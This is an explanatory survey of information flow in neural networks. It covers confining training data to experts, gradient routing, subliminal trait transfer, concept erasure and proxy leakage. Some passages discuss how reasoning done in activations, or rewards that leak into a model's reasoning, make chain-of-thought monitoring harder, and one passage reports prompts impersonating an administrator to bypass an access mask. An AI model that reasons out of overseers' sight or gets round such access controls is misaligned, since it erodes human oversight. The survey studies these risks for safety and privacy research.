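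Here L is the number of layers, d is the number of activations at each position, S is the length of the text in tokens, and the logarithms are rounded up. A model with 60 layers and 8,192 activations at each position, processing a text of 131,072 tokens, has a depth of 60 × (52 + 17 + 17) = 5,160. Doubling the number of layers doubles the depth, while doubling the number of activations increases it by less than 5%.

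Some changes to the architecture increase the depth far more. If this model fed its final activations back into its first layer 1,000 times without writing anything, the depth would be about 5 million. Sheffield and colleagues found no openly available model with written reasoning that had a depth above 17,000, and the figure has grown slowly. Switching to reasoning in activations, which several research groups have proposed, would therefore clearly raise the depth, and a developer could calculate the depth before training the model.

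The measured depth depends heavily on which points count as readable. DiffusionGemma refines a block of text over many steps instead of writing one token at a time. According to *How Transparent is DiffusionGemma?* (2026), its depth is 28.6 times that of a comparable Gemma model if the intermediate steps count as unreadable, and 1.1 times if they count as readable. Sheffield and colleagues count a point as readable if it meets three conditions: the model first learned to produce human-made material such as text there, it outputs only tokens that had a meaning in that material, and nobody has retrained it to use those tokens as a code for something else, such as activations. They deliberately ignore whether ordinary training later makes the text hard to follow, so a model with low depth can still produce visible reasoning that is misleading or unintelligible.

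Depth also doesn't show how much reasoning a model does without writing it down. A better-trained model can do more with the same number of steps, so unwritten reasoning can increase while the architectural limit stays the same. The UK AI Security Institute's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (December 2026) reported that the most capable models increasingly solve hard problems without visible reasoning. In *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (November 2026), Wang and colleagues at OpenAI found that this ability closely follows improvements in pretraining, the first and longest stage of training. Changes in architecture may also have contributed, but developers don't publish the depth of their leading models. Sheffield and colleagues consider such a contribution possible for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, whose reasoning is much harder to monitor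 than that of earlier models, though OpenAI's chief scientist has stated that its depth is within a factor of two of GPT-4's.

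## Can what a model learns from some data be confined to some of its weights?

Training data affect a model's answers through its weights, so confining the data means controlling which weights they change. A developer can guarantee confinement by training a separate module on each restricted source, as long as nothing learned from that source affects the rest of the model. Other methods train all the weights together and steer each source's updates towards chosen weights. In experiments these methods come close to confining the data, but the other weights still depend on the restricted sources.

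*Information Flow Control in Machine Learning through Modular Model Architecture* (Tiwari, Gururangan and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a company that trains a code-completion model on its own repositories, when each employee may read only some of them. A model trained on all the repositories could reveal code to employees who aren't allowed to read it, but one trained only on code that everyone can read would be less useful. Training a separate model for every combination of permissions is impossible, since 79 repositories have 2⁷⁹ combinations, about 600 billion trillion.

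Tiwari and colleagues extend noninterference to this case. They divide the training data D into domains d₁, …, dₘ, for example one per repository. A user's access policy a lists the domains that the user may read. Let M_D(a, x) be the probabilities of all possible outputs when a model trained on D receives the request x under policy a. Noninterference then means:

for all D, D′ and x: if dⱼ = d′ⱼ for every j in a, then M_D(a, x) = M_D′(a, x)

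The definition requires that if two training sets agree on the permitted domains, the models trained on them give the same output probabilities, however much the forbidden domains differ. Testing this directly would require retraining the model on every possible version of the forbidden data. A proof can instead treat training as part of the computation graph, with the training data as inputs and the trained weights as intermediate values. If no path leads from a forbidden domain to the output, the model satisfies the definition.

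### One expert for each domain

Tiwari and colleagues start with a model trained on public data and freeze its weights. For each domain, they add a small set of layers, called an adapter, and train it on that domain alone. These adapters are the experts. For each request, the software selects experts that the user may access, three by default, and combines their outputs.

An ordinary mixture-of-experts router would break the guarantee when selecting experts, even if the software let it pick only permitted ones. The router learns from all the training data, so its weights depend on the forbidden domains too. If a user may access experts A and B but not C, the router might still rank A above B for this user's request because of what it learned from C's data. That could change the answer even though C never runs. Routing can leak information between tokens in a similar way, but here the leaked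 information comes from the training data.

Tiwari and colleagues therefore replace the learned router with three other ways of selecting experts:

- If the user names the relevant domain, the software consults a table of how well each expert predicts text from each domain, and picks the best permitted experts. Each entry depends only on one expert and one domain's text.
- If the user does not name a domain, an existing language model, BERT, turns part of the user's text into a list of numbers. The software compares this list with a similar one for each permitted domain.
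- If there are very many domains, the software sorts them into groups of similar domains in advance. It then finds the group nearest to the user's text and compares the text only with the permitted domains in that group.

To combine the experts, the software gives each one a weight according to how well it has predicted the text so far:

weight of expert j = P(text | expert j) / Σᵢ P(text | expert i)

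If one selected expert assigns the text a probability of 0.006 and the other assigns it 0.002, dividing each by their sum gives weights of 0.75 and 0.25. The sum includes only the selected experts, which are all permitted, so this step reveals nothing about the others.

Tiwari and colleagues state that all their selection methods satisfy noninterference, but the one that uses groups appears not to, because it forms the groups from all the domains, including forbidden ones. Suppose each domain is a point on a line, with the permitted domains A at 0 and B at 4, and the software makes two groups. If the forbidden domain C is at 10, the groups are {A, B} and {C}, and the software selects both A and B for a user's text at 1. If C is at 5, the groups are {A} and {B, C}, and the software selects only A for the same text. The answer therefore depends on C's data. Forming the groups from public descriptions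 of the domains would prevent this.

The experiments used Reddit comments from 50 forums and code from 79 repositories. The table shows how much the experts reduced perplexity compared with the public model, for a user with access to every domain. For comparison, it also includes a single model trained on all the domains with no access control:

| Data | Separate experts | Single model |
|---|---|---|
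| Reddit comments | 38% | 48% |
| Code, by programming language | 44% to 62% | About 75% |

These gains are for a user who can access all 50 forums. For a user with access to only one, the average reduction was 11.5%. Much of the difference is unavoidable, because a single forum contains less information about the others. Models trained separately for particular access policies showed the same trend.

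Generating text took at most 1.9% longer than with the ordinary model, assuming three GPUs run the three experts at the same time, but the total computation is about three times as large. Merging the selected experts' weights into one expert avoids the extra computation, but on the Reddit data it reduced the largest gain from 38% to 29%.

### Experts trained by the data's owners

*FlexOlmo* (Shi, Bhagia and colleagues, 2025) applied a similar design to organisations that cannot share their data, such as hospitals. Each data owner takes a public model with 7 billion weights and adds a second expert to each layer. Training changes only the new expert and its row of the router, a list of numbers that determines the expert's score for each token. The public expert and the attention layers stay frozen, so every owner's expert learns to work with the same fixed model.

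To combine the experts, a developer puts them into one model and stacks their router rows. To remove a data source, the developer deletes its expert and that expert's row. With seven simulated private sources, the full model had 37 billion weights and averaged 52.4 over 31 tasks, compared with 42.4 for the public model. That is a rise of 24%, although the paper reports an average relative improvement of 41%. Removing the expert trained on news made the model worse at writing news and had little effect on other tasks.

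Shi and colleagues state that removing an expert completely removes the influence of its data. This follows from the graph if the owners train their experts and router rows separately. However, an optional last step lets each source's data affect the other sources' router rows. Each owner trains a classifier to find public documents that resemble their private data, and the developer then adjusts all the router rows together on the selected documents. Because the selection depends on the private data, some of a source's influence can remain after its expert is removed. Without this step, the strict guarantee holds, but the average score was 51.3 instead of 52.4.

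Keeping data in a separate expert also does not hide it from people who are allowed to use that expert. Shi and colleagues gave models the first 32 tokens of each of 10,000 documents from the mathematics data and generated ten continuations of each. They counted a document as extracted if any continuation was at least 90% similar to the original. The extraction rate was 0.1% for a public model that had never seen the data, 1.6% for the mathematics model alone and 0.7% for the combined model. For sensitive data, Shi and colleagues recommend training each expert with differential privacy, a method that limits how much any one training example can affect the weights.

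### Three claims about a private module

In August 2026, Huang and Singh (2026), in *Policy-Masked Private Experts*, separated three claims that developers might make about a restricted module:

1. The module does not run when a request lacks permission.
2. Training changed only the module and left the rest of the model as it was.
3. The model does better at a particular task with the module than without it.

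These claims were tested by adding 16 private experts to each of two layers in Qwen3-30B, an existing mixture of experts, and training the new experts to use software tools. Before the router picks any experts, the software applies a mask to the router's scores, much like the one for attention. If the user has permission, the mask sets the scores of the public experts in those two layers to −∞. Otherwise, it sets the private experts' scores to −∞. The software reads permission from trusted data outside the prompt and refuses permission if that data is missing or malformed.

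The first claim held in every test. Huang and Singh tried 64 scenarios, including prompts that imitated an administrator and batches that mixed permitted and forbidden requests. The scenarios produced 96 events in which the software should have denied access, and no private expert ran in any of them. To test the second claim, they compared the public weights before and after three training runs and found no change.

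The comparison was a LoRA with almost the same number of weights, which adds small trainable matrices to existing layers. A switch was supposed to turn the LoRA off for forbidden requests, but its matrices still ran 1,225 times during those requests, compared with about 2.9 million times during permitted ones. The first claim allows no exceptions, so the LoRA fails it, though these runs may not have changed any answers. The failure may be specific to this implementation, since software that removed the LoRA from the computation graph would pass.

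The third claim depended on the test:

| Model and task | Public experts | Private experts |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen, exact tool calls | 56.0% | 61.0% |
| Qwen, tasks that need a tool | 50.7% | 72.0% |
| Qwen, tools with complex constraints | 15.0% | 14.4% |
| DeepSeek-V2-Lite, exact tool calls | 9.0% | 36.0% |

The gain in the first row is five answers out of 100, which is weak evidence. The second and fourth rows show clear improvements, and the third shows none, even though the mask worked perfectly there too.

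The first two claims together imply noninterference for the private training data, provided the software around the model works correctly. A forbidden request uses only public weights, and those weights would have been the same whatever the private data contained. Both claims are needed. If training had also changed the shared attention layers, for example, the private data could affect a forbidden request even if no private expert ran.

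But neither claim shows that the model lacks an ability when the module is off, because the model may have learned the same ability from other data. For example, Qwen's public experts already produced 56% of the tool calls correctly. Improvement with the module on doesn't show that the ability was missing without it, since a model can improve at something it could already do.

Even leaving data out of training does not guarantee that a model lacks the corresponding ability. *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control* (Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues, 2026) trained models on children's stories and left out certain categories, such as stories about deadlines and time limits. A model that had never trained on these stories learned enough from the others to predict them as well as an ordinary model did after 65% of its training.

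### Steering updates inside one network

Training separate experts, like filtering out restricted data, requires the developer to label which data are restricted, and those labels are often wrong. *Beyond Data Filtering* (Shilov, Cloud and colleagues, 2025) cites a classifier that caught 98% of documents about hazardous biology, but only 44% of the documents it flagged were actually about hazardous biology. Any restricted documents that such a classifier misses go into the general training data, and the shared weights learn from them.

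Gradient routing is a way to confine what a model learns even when some labels are missing. Cloud, Goldman-Wetzler and colleagues (2024), in *Gradient Routing*, change the procedure that computes the updates to the weights, called backpropagation. This procedure works backwards through the computation graph from the loss L. The derivative at each node v combines the derivatives at the nodes u that read it:

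∂L/∂v = Σᵤ α(v, u) × ∂L/∂u × ∂u/∂v

In ordinary training, every α is 1. In gradient routing, the developer can set α to 0 on certain edges for certain examples, so that those examples do not update the weights behind those edges. The answer the model computes stays the same. In code, for an activation h and a mask m, this takes one line:

```
out = m * h + (1 - m) * h.detach()
```

The result always equals h. The function `detach` makes the software treat h as a constant when it computes the updates, so an example with m = 0 does not change the weights through h.

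Cloud and colleagues use gradient routing to remove a capability. They add extra neurons to the network, route the updates from restricted data to them during training, and delete them afterwards. They tested this on children's stories, with stories about forests and trees as the restricted data. When some of those stories lacked labels, gradient routing removed more of the model's ability to predict them than filtering the training data did. It also made the model worse at predicting other stories, especially when Cloud and colleagues routed a lot of data.

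Cloud and colleagues explain the result by an effect they call absorption. The extra neurons learn features from the labelled stories that also help predict similar stories without labels. This leaves smaller errors on the unlabelled stories, so training does less to make the other weights learn the same features. In another experiment, they routed only the token "California" to one position in the activations of a language model. That position also became associated with Oregon, Texas and Sacramento, although they had not routed those words.

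In larger models, the chosen neurons can also absorb related material. Cloud and colleagues routed 20 virology words, such as "virus" and "antibodies", to a small group of neurons in a model with 0.7 billion weights. Deleting these neurons damaged the whole model, raising the loss by 1.69 on texts about hazardous biology and by 1.94 on ordinary text. They repaired the model with a little training on ordinary text, then retrained it on two of the biology texts. The loss on hazardous biology was then still 0.18 higher than before the deletion, but the loss on ordinary text was only 0.03 higher.

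Shilov and colleagues changed what the mask blocks. Masking the derivatives of activations still lets restricted examples update some of the shared weights, and also disturbs updates elsewhere. Their method, selective gradient masking, computes all the updates normally and then discards those to the shared weights. It sets aside a few attention heads and neurons for the restricted data and treats each example according to its label:

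| Label | Weights used in the computation | Weights updated |
|---|---|---|
| Restricted | All | Set-aside weights |
| Permitted | Shared weights | Shared weights |
| None | All | All |

After training, the developer sets the set-aside weights to zero. The model then does without them, as it practised doing on the permitted examples.

This does not give noninterference, even if every restricted example has the right label. The set-aside weights learn from restricted data and then help compute the output for unlabelled examples, so they affect how those examples update the shared weights. Suppose the right output for an unlabelled example is 10 and the shared weights produce 6. If the set-aside weights add 3, the error is 1, and the shared weights change a little. If the set-aside weights add nothing, the error is 4, and the shared weights change more. This difference remains in the shared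 weights after the developer deletes the set-aside weights.

The same path makes absorption possible, because the set-aside weights can reduce what the shared weights learn from unlabelled examples only by affecting the updates to those shared weights. The methods of Tiwari and FlexOlmo have no such path, but they offer no protection when restricted documents end up in the public data.

### Measuring what remains

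Without a proof, researchers have to estimate how much of the restricted data's influence remains. Shilov and colleagues did this with stories in English and Spanish, treating Spanish as the restricted data. They trained ordinary models on all the English stories and varying amounts of Spanish, which showed how much Spanish text a model needs to reach a given loss. They then left some of the Spanish unlabelled, trained a model with selective gradient masking, deleted its set-aside weights and measured its loss on Spanish:

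leakage = Spanish tokens that would give an ordinary model the same loss / unlabelled Spanish tokens

In one test, 20% of the Spanish text, or 144 million tokens, was unlabelled. The model predicted Spanish as well as an ordinary model trained on 965,000 tokens of it. Dividing 965,000 by 144 million gives a leakage of about 0.007. Filtering has a leakage of 1 by definition, because the model learns normally from every restricted document the filter misses. In the largest model, which had 64 million weights, leakage stayed between 0.005 and 0.02 when up to 40% of the Spanish was unlabelled, and it was higher in smaller models.

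These are good results for imperfect labels, but 965,000 tokens is as much text as several long novels. The measure is also an average over all the Spanish text, so it might not reveal that the shared weights had learned one particular sentence. In this experiment, Shilov and colleagues also let Spanish text update the embeddings, the lists of numbers that represent each token at the start of the network. English text uses the same embeddings, and they remain after the deletion.

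Another test is to retrain the model on restricted data and see how quickly it recovers. Shilov and colleagues removed biology from a model with 254 million weights trained on Wikipedia, and compared several methods. One was RMU, which alters a finished model by disrupting its activations on restricted text. The table shows how many tokens of biology each model needed before it predicted biology as well as an ordinary model:

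| Method | Biology tokens needed |
|---|---|
| RMU | 13 million |
| Filtering out biology | 85 million |
| Filtering out biology and related subjects | 92 million |
| Selective gradient masking | 92 million |

Masking therefore did much better than RMU and about as well as filtering. The masked model was also slightly worse at other subjects, as if it had been trained 5% less. When Shilov and colleagues compared it with equally weak filtered models, its advantage over filtering out only biology disappeared late in retraining.

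Slow recovery is not the same as a lack of influence, though. In November 2026, Glarou and Jaggi (2026), in *DETER*, filtered medical documents out of the training data and then used some of those documents to make the model worse at medicine. After every 50 ordinary training steps, they took one step that increased the loss on medical text. The final weights therefore depended directly on the restricted documents. For a model with about 1 billion weights, they measured how much medical text it took to reach the loss of an unfiltered model:

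| Method | Medical tokens needed |
|---|---|
| Filtering documents | 0.10 million |
| Filtering, followed by RMU | 0.15 million |
| Filtering individual tokens | 0.23 million |
| Filtering with repeated suppression | 2.09 million |

The model that had used the restricted data during training was the hardest to retrain. A filtered model has learned little from restricted text but may still be able to learn from it quickly. Even so, 2.09 million tokens is only about a ten-thousandth of the model's original training text, so someone with the weights and some medical articles could undo the suppression with little additional training.

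Roland and colleagues, who trained the models on children's stories, deliberately gave up strict isolation. Their model has a shared core and a small module for each restricted subject. A restricted example always updates its subject's module and also updates the core with a set probability, which was 0.5 in the experiment with subjects such as virology and cybersecurity. Updating the core helps the model learn the subject but leaves some of what it learns there. With this design, one training run can replace several. For five combinations of permitted subjects, training took a fifth as much compute as filtering the data and training five models. In models with 50 million to 5 billion weights, switching off a module gave results close to those of filtering.

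### Traits that pass through unrelated data

Restricted data can also influence a model that never trains on them, if that model learns from text written by another model that did. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026) describes an effect called subliminal learning, which Cloud and a different group of researchers reported in 2025. They told one model, the teacher, that it was obsessed with cats and had it continue lists of numbers, then trained a second model, the student, on those numbers. The lists never mentioned cats, but the student sometimes named cats as its favourite animal.

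A model with three weights shows how this can happen. Suppose that a + b determines how much the model favours cats and b + c determines which numbers it writes. Both models start with all three weights at 0:

| | a | b | c | Cats (a + b) | Numbers (b + c) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Teacher, after training on cats | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0 | 0.2 | 0.1 |
| Student, after matching the teacher's numbers | 0 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.1 |

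Training the teacher on cats changes b, which also changes the teacher's numbers. The student matches those numbers by changing b and c equally, and the change to b makes the student favour cats too.

A similar argument works for larger networks if the changes are small. Let the student's weights be θ and the teacher's θ + v, and let the matrix J describe how the outputs on the training prompts respond to small changes in each weight. The two models' outputs then differ by about Jv. A training step that reduces the squared difference moves the student's weights by a positive multiple of JᵀJv, and

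v · JᵀJv = ‖Jv‖² ≥ 0

So the step never points away from the teacher's weights, whatever the prompts are about. This argument holds only if both models start from the same weights. If the student's numbers depended on c − b instead of b + c, training it to match the teacher would lower b and weaken its preference for cats.

The theory, along with failed attempts to transfer traits between models with different starting weights, suggested that subliminal learning required shared starting weights. Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026), in *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, found that it does not. They gave teachers a preference for an animal and trained many students on the teachers' numbers. They also trained control students on numbers from models without the preference. The table shows how many students had a stronger preference than every control, and how much the teacher had raised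 the animal's probability in those students:

| Teacher and student | Students above every control | Median increase, percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| Pythia, same model | 97% | 35.3 |
| Pythia, same starting weights, different data order | 47% | 6.0 |
| Pythia, different starting weights and data order | 19% | 0.8 |
| OLMo, same model | 86% | 9.6 |
| OLMo, same starting weights, different data | 37% | 2.1 |
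| OLMo, different starting weights and data | 37% | 2.5 |

Transfer was by far strongest when teacher and student were copies of the same model. Sharing only the starting weights made a clear difference in Pythia but not in OLMo. Some preferences even passed between Pythia and OLMo, which have different architectures.

Some of the transfer seems to have a simpler cause than shared weights. Tang and colleagues counted how often the teacher's lists began with each number, then replaced all the numbers in another set of lists with random ones drawn at the same frequencies. These lists kept 40% to 92% of the effect in Pythia but only 5% to 36% in OLMo. The teacher's preference had therefore changed how often it used certain numbers, and a student could learn from those frequencies alone. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* attributes the effect to training with LoRA, but Tang and colleagues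 also found it when they trained all the weights of a Pythia model.

This is a problem for any system of separate experts. If a developer trains a public expert on text from a model that includes a private expert, the private data can influence the public expert even if the text never mentions that data. Removing suspicious words does not prevent this. To keep the guarantee, the developer has to label generated text with every domain that influenced the model that wrote it, just as Denning's rules label a number computed from secret data.

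### Rewards that affect more than their target

Shared weights can also carry the effect of a reward from one part of a model's output to another. In the three-weight model, let a + b now determine the reasoning the model writes, and let b + c determine its final answer. Rewarding only the answer changes b, so the reasoning changes too. This matters to developers who leave the reasoning unrewarded so they can use it to monitor the model.

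Using one network for the reasoning and another for the answer removes the path through b. But the reward for the answer will reinforce whatever reasoning tends to produce highly rewarded answers if it also updates the reasoning network. A developer can prevent this by not updating the reasoning network with that reward, but then the network cannot learn from it to reason better.

Glarou and Jaggi's suppression of medical knowledge had a side effect of this kind, making their models worse at biology even though the suppression steps used only medical documents. In the smallest model, the loss on biology questions was 1.01 higher than with neither filtering nor suppression, whereas filtering alone raised it by 0.49. In the largest model, the increases were 0.59 and 0.44, but Glarou and Jaggi also used weaker suppression there, so the smaller side effect may not be due to the model's size.

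Cloud and colleagues used gradient routing to keep the effects of different rewards apart. They trained an agent to move around a small grid with a diamond square that it should reach and a ghost square that it should avoid. The reward differed between the two squares in only some episodes, and the agent could tell which ones. With ordinary rewards, the agent learned to avoid the ghost in episodes where reaching it was punished and to go to it in the others.

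Cloud and colleagues then gave the agent two experts. When the training software could identify the square, it updated only the expert for that square. In the other episodes, it updated the network normally. After training, they steered the agent with the diamond expert. When the software could identify the square in only 5% of episodes, the agent did about as well as agents trained by other methods with six times as much supervision.

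This network had only about 273,000 weights. *Gradient Routing Localizes and Removes Unintended Behaviors in RL* (2026) applies the method to language models with up to 8 billion weights, using adapters on a frozen model. The method requires the model to behave sensibly after the developer removes the unwanted part, which Cloud and colleagues do not expect to be true in general.

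## If nothing leads from a secret to an output, can the output still reveal it?

Even if no path leads from a secret to an output, the output can reveal the secret if the network reads something else that is correlated with it. To prevent this, a designer has to weaken the correlation, which usually destroys useful information too.

### Influence and correlation

Let the secret S be a bit that is equally likely to be 0 or 1, and let P be a permitted bit that equals S 90% of the time. A network reads only P and outputs it. Changing S while P stays the same never changes the output, so the network satisfies noninterference. But anyone who sees the output can guess S correctly 90% of the time.

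We can express this in bits. Before seeing the output, an observer has one bit of uncertainty about S. Afterwards, the remaining uncertainty is

H(S | output) = 0.9 × log₂(1/0.9) + 0.1 × log₂(1/0.1) = 0.137 + 0.332 = 0.469

so the output carries 1 − 0.469 = 0.531 bits about S. All of this was already in P. An observer who knows P learns nothing more about S from the output, and this is true of any network that reads only P. Noninterference therefore limits what the network adds to the permitted data, but not what those data reveal.

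An output can also depend on a secret but, by itself, reveal nothing about it. Suppose a second network reads S and a permitted bit K, which is a fair coin flip unrelated to S, and outputs 1 if the two differ and 0 otherwise. Changing S while K stays the same always changes the output, but the output is equally likely to be 0 or 1 whatever S is.

| Network's output | Does changing S change it? | Information about S |
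|---|---|---|
| P | Never | 0.53 bits |
| Whether S and K differ | Always | None, unless the observer knows K |

### Noninterference as a missing causal effect

Tschantz, Datta and colleagues (2014), in *A Methodology for Information Flow Experiments*, proved that noninterference is the same as the absence of a certain causal effect. They wanted to find out how companies such as Google use visitors' data, without access to the companies' programs. They described a system with structural equations, in which each variable is a function of other variables and possibly of chance. An experiment replaces a variable's equation with a fixed value, written X := x. X has an effect on Y, given Z := z, if there are two values x₁ and x₂ for which

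distribution of Y when X := x₁ and Z := z ≠ distribution of Y when X := x₂ and Z := z

Let X be the restricted inputs, Y the protected outputs and Z the permitted inputs. The system violates noninterference exactly when the restricted inputs affect the protected outputs for some setting of the permitted inputs. Both definitions compare runs with the same permitted inputs and different restricted ones. The experimenter sets both kinds of input, so any correlation between them in ordinary data doesn't matter.

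Holding the permitted inputs fixed also hides some real effects. Suppose an illness causes a gap in someone's employment, and a lender's model reads the employment record but not the medical one. With the employment record held fixed, the illness has no effect on the decision. But if the applicant had stayed healthy, there would have been no gap and the lender might have approved the loan, so the illness can affect the decision by a route outside the network.

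Tschantz and colleagues describe a similar problem with Google. Google could pass a visitor's data to an advertiser, whose response changes the advertisements Google shows. Google and the advertiser together would then violate noninterference, although Google alone might satisfy it. Whether noninterference holds therefore depends on what the analyst includes in the system.

They also proved that nobody can establish interference with certainty from the outside, because a system that ignores its inputs could produce any outputs an analyst observes. Randomised experiments can make it very unlikely that the system ignores its inputs, but a designer who has the computation graph can prove that a path is missing.

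### Decisions made without a protected attribute

A lender or employer might try to avoid discrimination by leaving race or sex out of a model's inputs. Dwork, Hardt and colleagues (2011), in *Fairness Through Awareness*, call this "fairness through blindness" and argue that it fails because other data often encode the same attribute. They cite a study that used the sexual preferences of a man's male friends to predict whether he was interested in men, so deleting this information from his own profile would not hide it. Redlining, which denies financial services to certain neighbourhoods, can also exclude people by race without asking about it. The people who run such a system may not know that its data encode the attribute.

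Weak clues can add up to a strong one. Suppose a person's browsing history contains 101 clues to a yes-or-no attribute that half the population has. Each clue is right 60% of the time, and their errors are independent. A model that follows the majority is right about 98% of the time, and deleting any one clue barely changes its accuracy.

Chen and Xiao (2026), in *Beyond the Name*, measured how well language models can recover an applicant's background from a résumé without names or other obvious fields. They wrote 20 résumés for professional jobs in Sydney and made 31 versions of each, which differed only in a section on topics such as community involvement and interests. Every version listed English as the only language, because earlier research had traced most of the leakage to listed languages. Nine openly available models then chose one of five backgrounds (Anglo, First Nations, Chinese,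 Indian or Vietnamese) or answered that they could not tell.

The models identified the intended background in 75.7% of cases overall. With explicit clues, every model was right every time. With the faintest clues, the rate ranged from 8.6% to 69% across models. These numbers don't show how often real résumés contain such clues, because Chen and Xiao added the clues deliberately. *Fairness Beyond Anonymization* (2026) found that gender was still strongly recoverable from German résumés written by language models after anonymisation and the removal of gendered wording.

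A model may not use an attribute even when it can be recovered. When the models in Chen and Xiao's study scored the résumés for a job, any common difference between the minority and Anglo versions was below 0.13 points out of 100. This is only weak evidence that the models would treat real applicants equally, because most of the models recommended shortlisting everyone.

### Looking for proxies one at a time

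An organisation can also remove proxies, the permitted variables that are correlated with the protected attribute. *Underrepresentation, Label Bias, and Proxies* (2025) notes that this approach is popular and that policymakers may expect it. But the organisation has to decide which variables count as proxies.

In *Now You See Me Now You Don't*, Sharma (2026), who works at the lending company Upstart, proposes judging each variable by its most revealing value or range of values. Suppose that 10% of applicants belong to a protected group, and a variable is 1 for one in twenty members and 0 for everyone else. The variable carries only 0.017 bits of information about membership on average, but a value of 1 identifies a member with certainty. A model could treat the members with a value of 1 differently, and the average would hardly reveal it.

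Sharma's test uses the Bayes factor, which measures how many times more common a value is among members of the group than among other people. This sets the same standard of evidence for groups of different sizes. If the threshold is 19 and half of all applicants belong to the group, a value counts as a proxy when at least 95% of the people who have it are members. If the group makes up 3% of applicants, the value counts as a proxy when at least 37% of the people who have it are members.

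The test examines one variable at a time, so it can miss combinations. Each of the 101 clues in the browsing history has a Bayes factor of only 1.5 and would pass, even though together they reveal the attribute almost perfectly.

### Training against an adversary

Instead of choosing which variables to remove, a designer can train a network to hide the attribute in its activations. Elazar and Goldberg (2018), in *Adversarial Removal of Demographic Attributes from Text Data*, tested an early method of this kind on Twitter messages. An encoder turned each message into a list of numbers. From this list, a classifier predicted something harmless, such as whether the message was positive, while a second network, the adversary, predicted the author's race, gender or age. The adversary learned to predict as well as it could, and the encoder and classifier learned to minimise

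classifier's loss − λ × adversary's loss

This rewards the encoder for keeping what the classifier needs and removing what helps the adversary. During training, the adversary's accuracy fell to about 50%, the level of guessing, which suggested that the attribute was gone. Elazar and Goldberg then froze the encoder and trained a new network, the attacker, to recover the attribute from the same lists:

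| Classifier's task | Attribute | Attacker's accuracy, no adversary in training | Attacker's accuracy, with adversary |
|---|---|---|---|
| Positive or negative message | Race | 64.5% | 56.0% |
| Message mentions another user | Race | 71.5% | 63.1% |
| Message mentions another user | Gender | 60.1% | 58.5% |
| Message mentions another user | Age | 59.4% | 57.3% |

The attacker had the same design as the adversary and trained on the same messages. It likely succeeded because the encoder was fixed while the attacker trained, whereas the encoder had kept changing to defeat the adversary. Using larger adversaries or several at once reduced the leakage but did not eliminate it. When one network fails to find information, that is poor evidence that the information is absent. Elazar and Goldberg concluded that designers should not rely on this method to hide an attribute.

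### An exact guarantee against linear predictors

*LEACE* (Belrose, Schneider-Joseph and colleagues, 2023) presents least-squares concept erasure, a method that edits a network's activations so that no linear predictor (a weighted sum of the activations plus a constant) can recover a chosen attribute. This guarantee doesn't depend on training an adversary.

The guarantee holds exactly when every group has the same average activations. Suppose that this is true of two groups. The proof that a linear predictor then can't tell them apart has three steps:

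1. Replace each person's prediction with the average prediction for their group. For any convex loss, which includes most of the usual ones, this can't make the average loss worse.
2. For a linear predictor, a group's average prediction is the prediction for the group's average activations.
3. Those averages are the same for both groups, so everyone now has the same prediction. A predictor that ignores the activations therefore does at least as well as the original one.

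To make the averages equal, LEACE first rescales the activations so that they are uncorrelated and have equal variance. Let μ be the overall average in these new coordinates, and let u be a list of numbers of length 1 that points from one group's average to the other's. The edit is

r(x) = x − u (u · (x − μ))

which removes only the differences along u. LEACE then reverses the rescaling. Of all edits of this general form that meet the guarantee, it changes the activations least.

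Equal averages don't prevent a nonlinear predictor from telling the groups apart. Suppose that an activation is −1 or 1, equally often, for everyone in group A, and always 0 for group B. Both averages are 0, so LEACE changes nothing. But two ReLU nodes can compute

ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x)

which is 1 for everyone in group A and 0 for everyone in group B.

Belrose and colleagues tested LEACE on short biographies processed by BERT. After the edit, linear classifiers could no longer recover the person's gender, while accuracy in predicting their profession fell only from 79.3% to 77.3%. Before the edit, the profession classifier's accuracy typically differed by 19.8 percentage points between men and women in the same profession. The edit reduced this gap to 8.4 points, but retraining the classifier on the edited activations raised it to 15.8. Gender therefore still affected even a linear classifier's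 accuracy among people in the same profession.

### What nonlinear predictors recover

In November 2026, He, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Erasing the Wrong Thing*, measured how much LEACE leaves behind. They used photographs of faces labelled with attributes such as smiling, and applied LEACE to the activations of four image models. Their score, AUROC, is the probability that a predictor ranks a random person with the attribute above a random person without it, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The ranges cover the four models, averaged over 85 combinations of attributes:

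| Predictor after LEACE | AUROC |
|---|---|
| Linear, on the data used to compute the edit | 0.500 |
| Linear, on new photographs | 0.538 to 0.554 |
| Small neural network, on new photographs | 0.863 to 0.903 |

The first row follows from the proof, so it isn't evidence about whether other predictors can recover the attribute. Even the linear guarantee held only approximately on new photographs, because the groups' averages differed slightly from those in the original data. The neural network still recovered most of the attributes well.

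Other methods try to block nonlinear predictors too. The method in *Nonlinear Concept Erasure* (Saillenfest and Lemberger, 2025) keeps only some dimensions of the activations. The fewer it keeps, the harder the attribute is to recover, and in some settings recovery fell almost to the level of guessing. *Fundamental Limits of Perfect Concept Erasure* (2025) gives a function that erases an attribute perfectly, but only if the activations take finitely many values and their distribution is known. That distribution can be hard to estimate from limited data.

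Simai, Ravfogel and Shaham (2026), in *Principled Nonlinear Concept Erasure and Steering*, train an encoder to turn activations x into a new list z, and a decoder to reconstruct x from z and the attribute c. The training loss is

reconstruction error + λ × dependence between z and c

The decoder receives the attribute c separately, so z doesn't need to contain it. If the reconstruction is perfect and z is independent of c, z provably keeps everything about x except the attribute. After the method was applied to BERT's activations for the same kind of biographies, classifiers recovered gender with about 56% accuracy, roughly the level of guessing on those data. They predicted profession with about 74% accuracy, compared with 56% to 61% for two versions of the strongest earlier method.

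Training on a finite set of examples doesn't guarantee either of the theorem's conditions, so the evidence that gender has been removed is, again, that classifiers failed to find it. Belrose and colleagues suspect that no method can block every nonlinear predictor without damaging the activations, unless the designer knows in detail how the data arose. In the worst case, the activations could contain the attribute in encrypted form. They add that a designer who knows how the data arose may be able to remove the information by breaking the causal links that carry it.

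### What hiding a secret costs

Even a perfect method loses information when the useful data are correlated with the secret. The first example in this section is an extreme case. Suppose that a network reads only P, and outputs 1 with probability a when P is 1 and with probability b when P is 0. The probability that it outputs 1 is then

0.9a + 0.1b if S is 1

0.1a + 0.9b if S is 0

The output reveals nothing about S only if these are equal, which requires a = b. The network must therefore ignore P completely.

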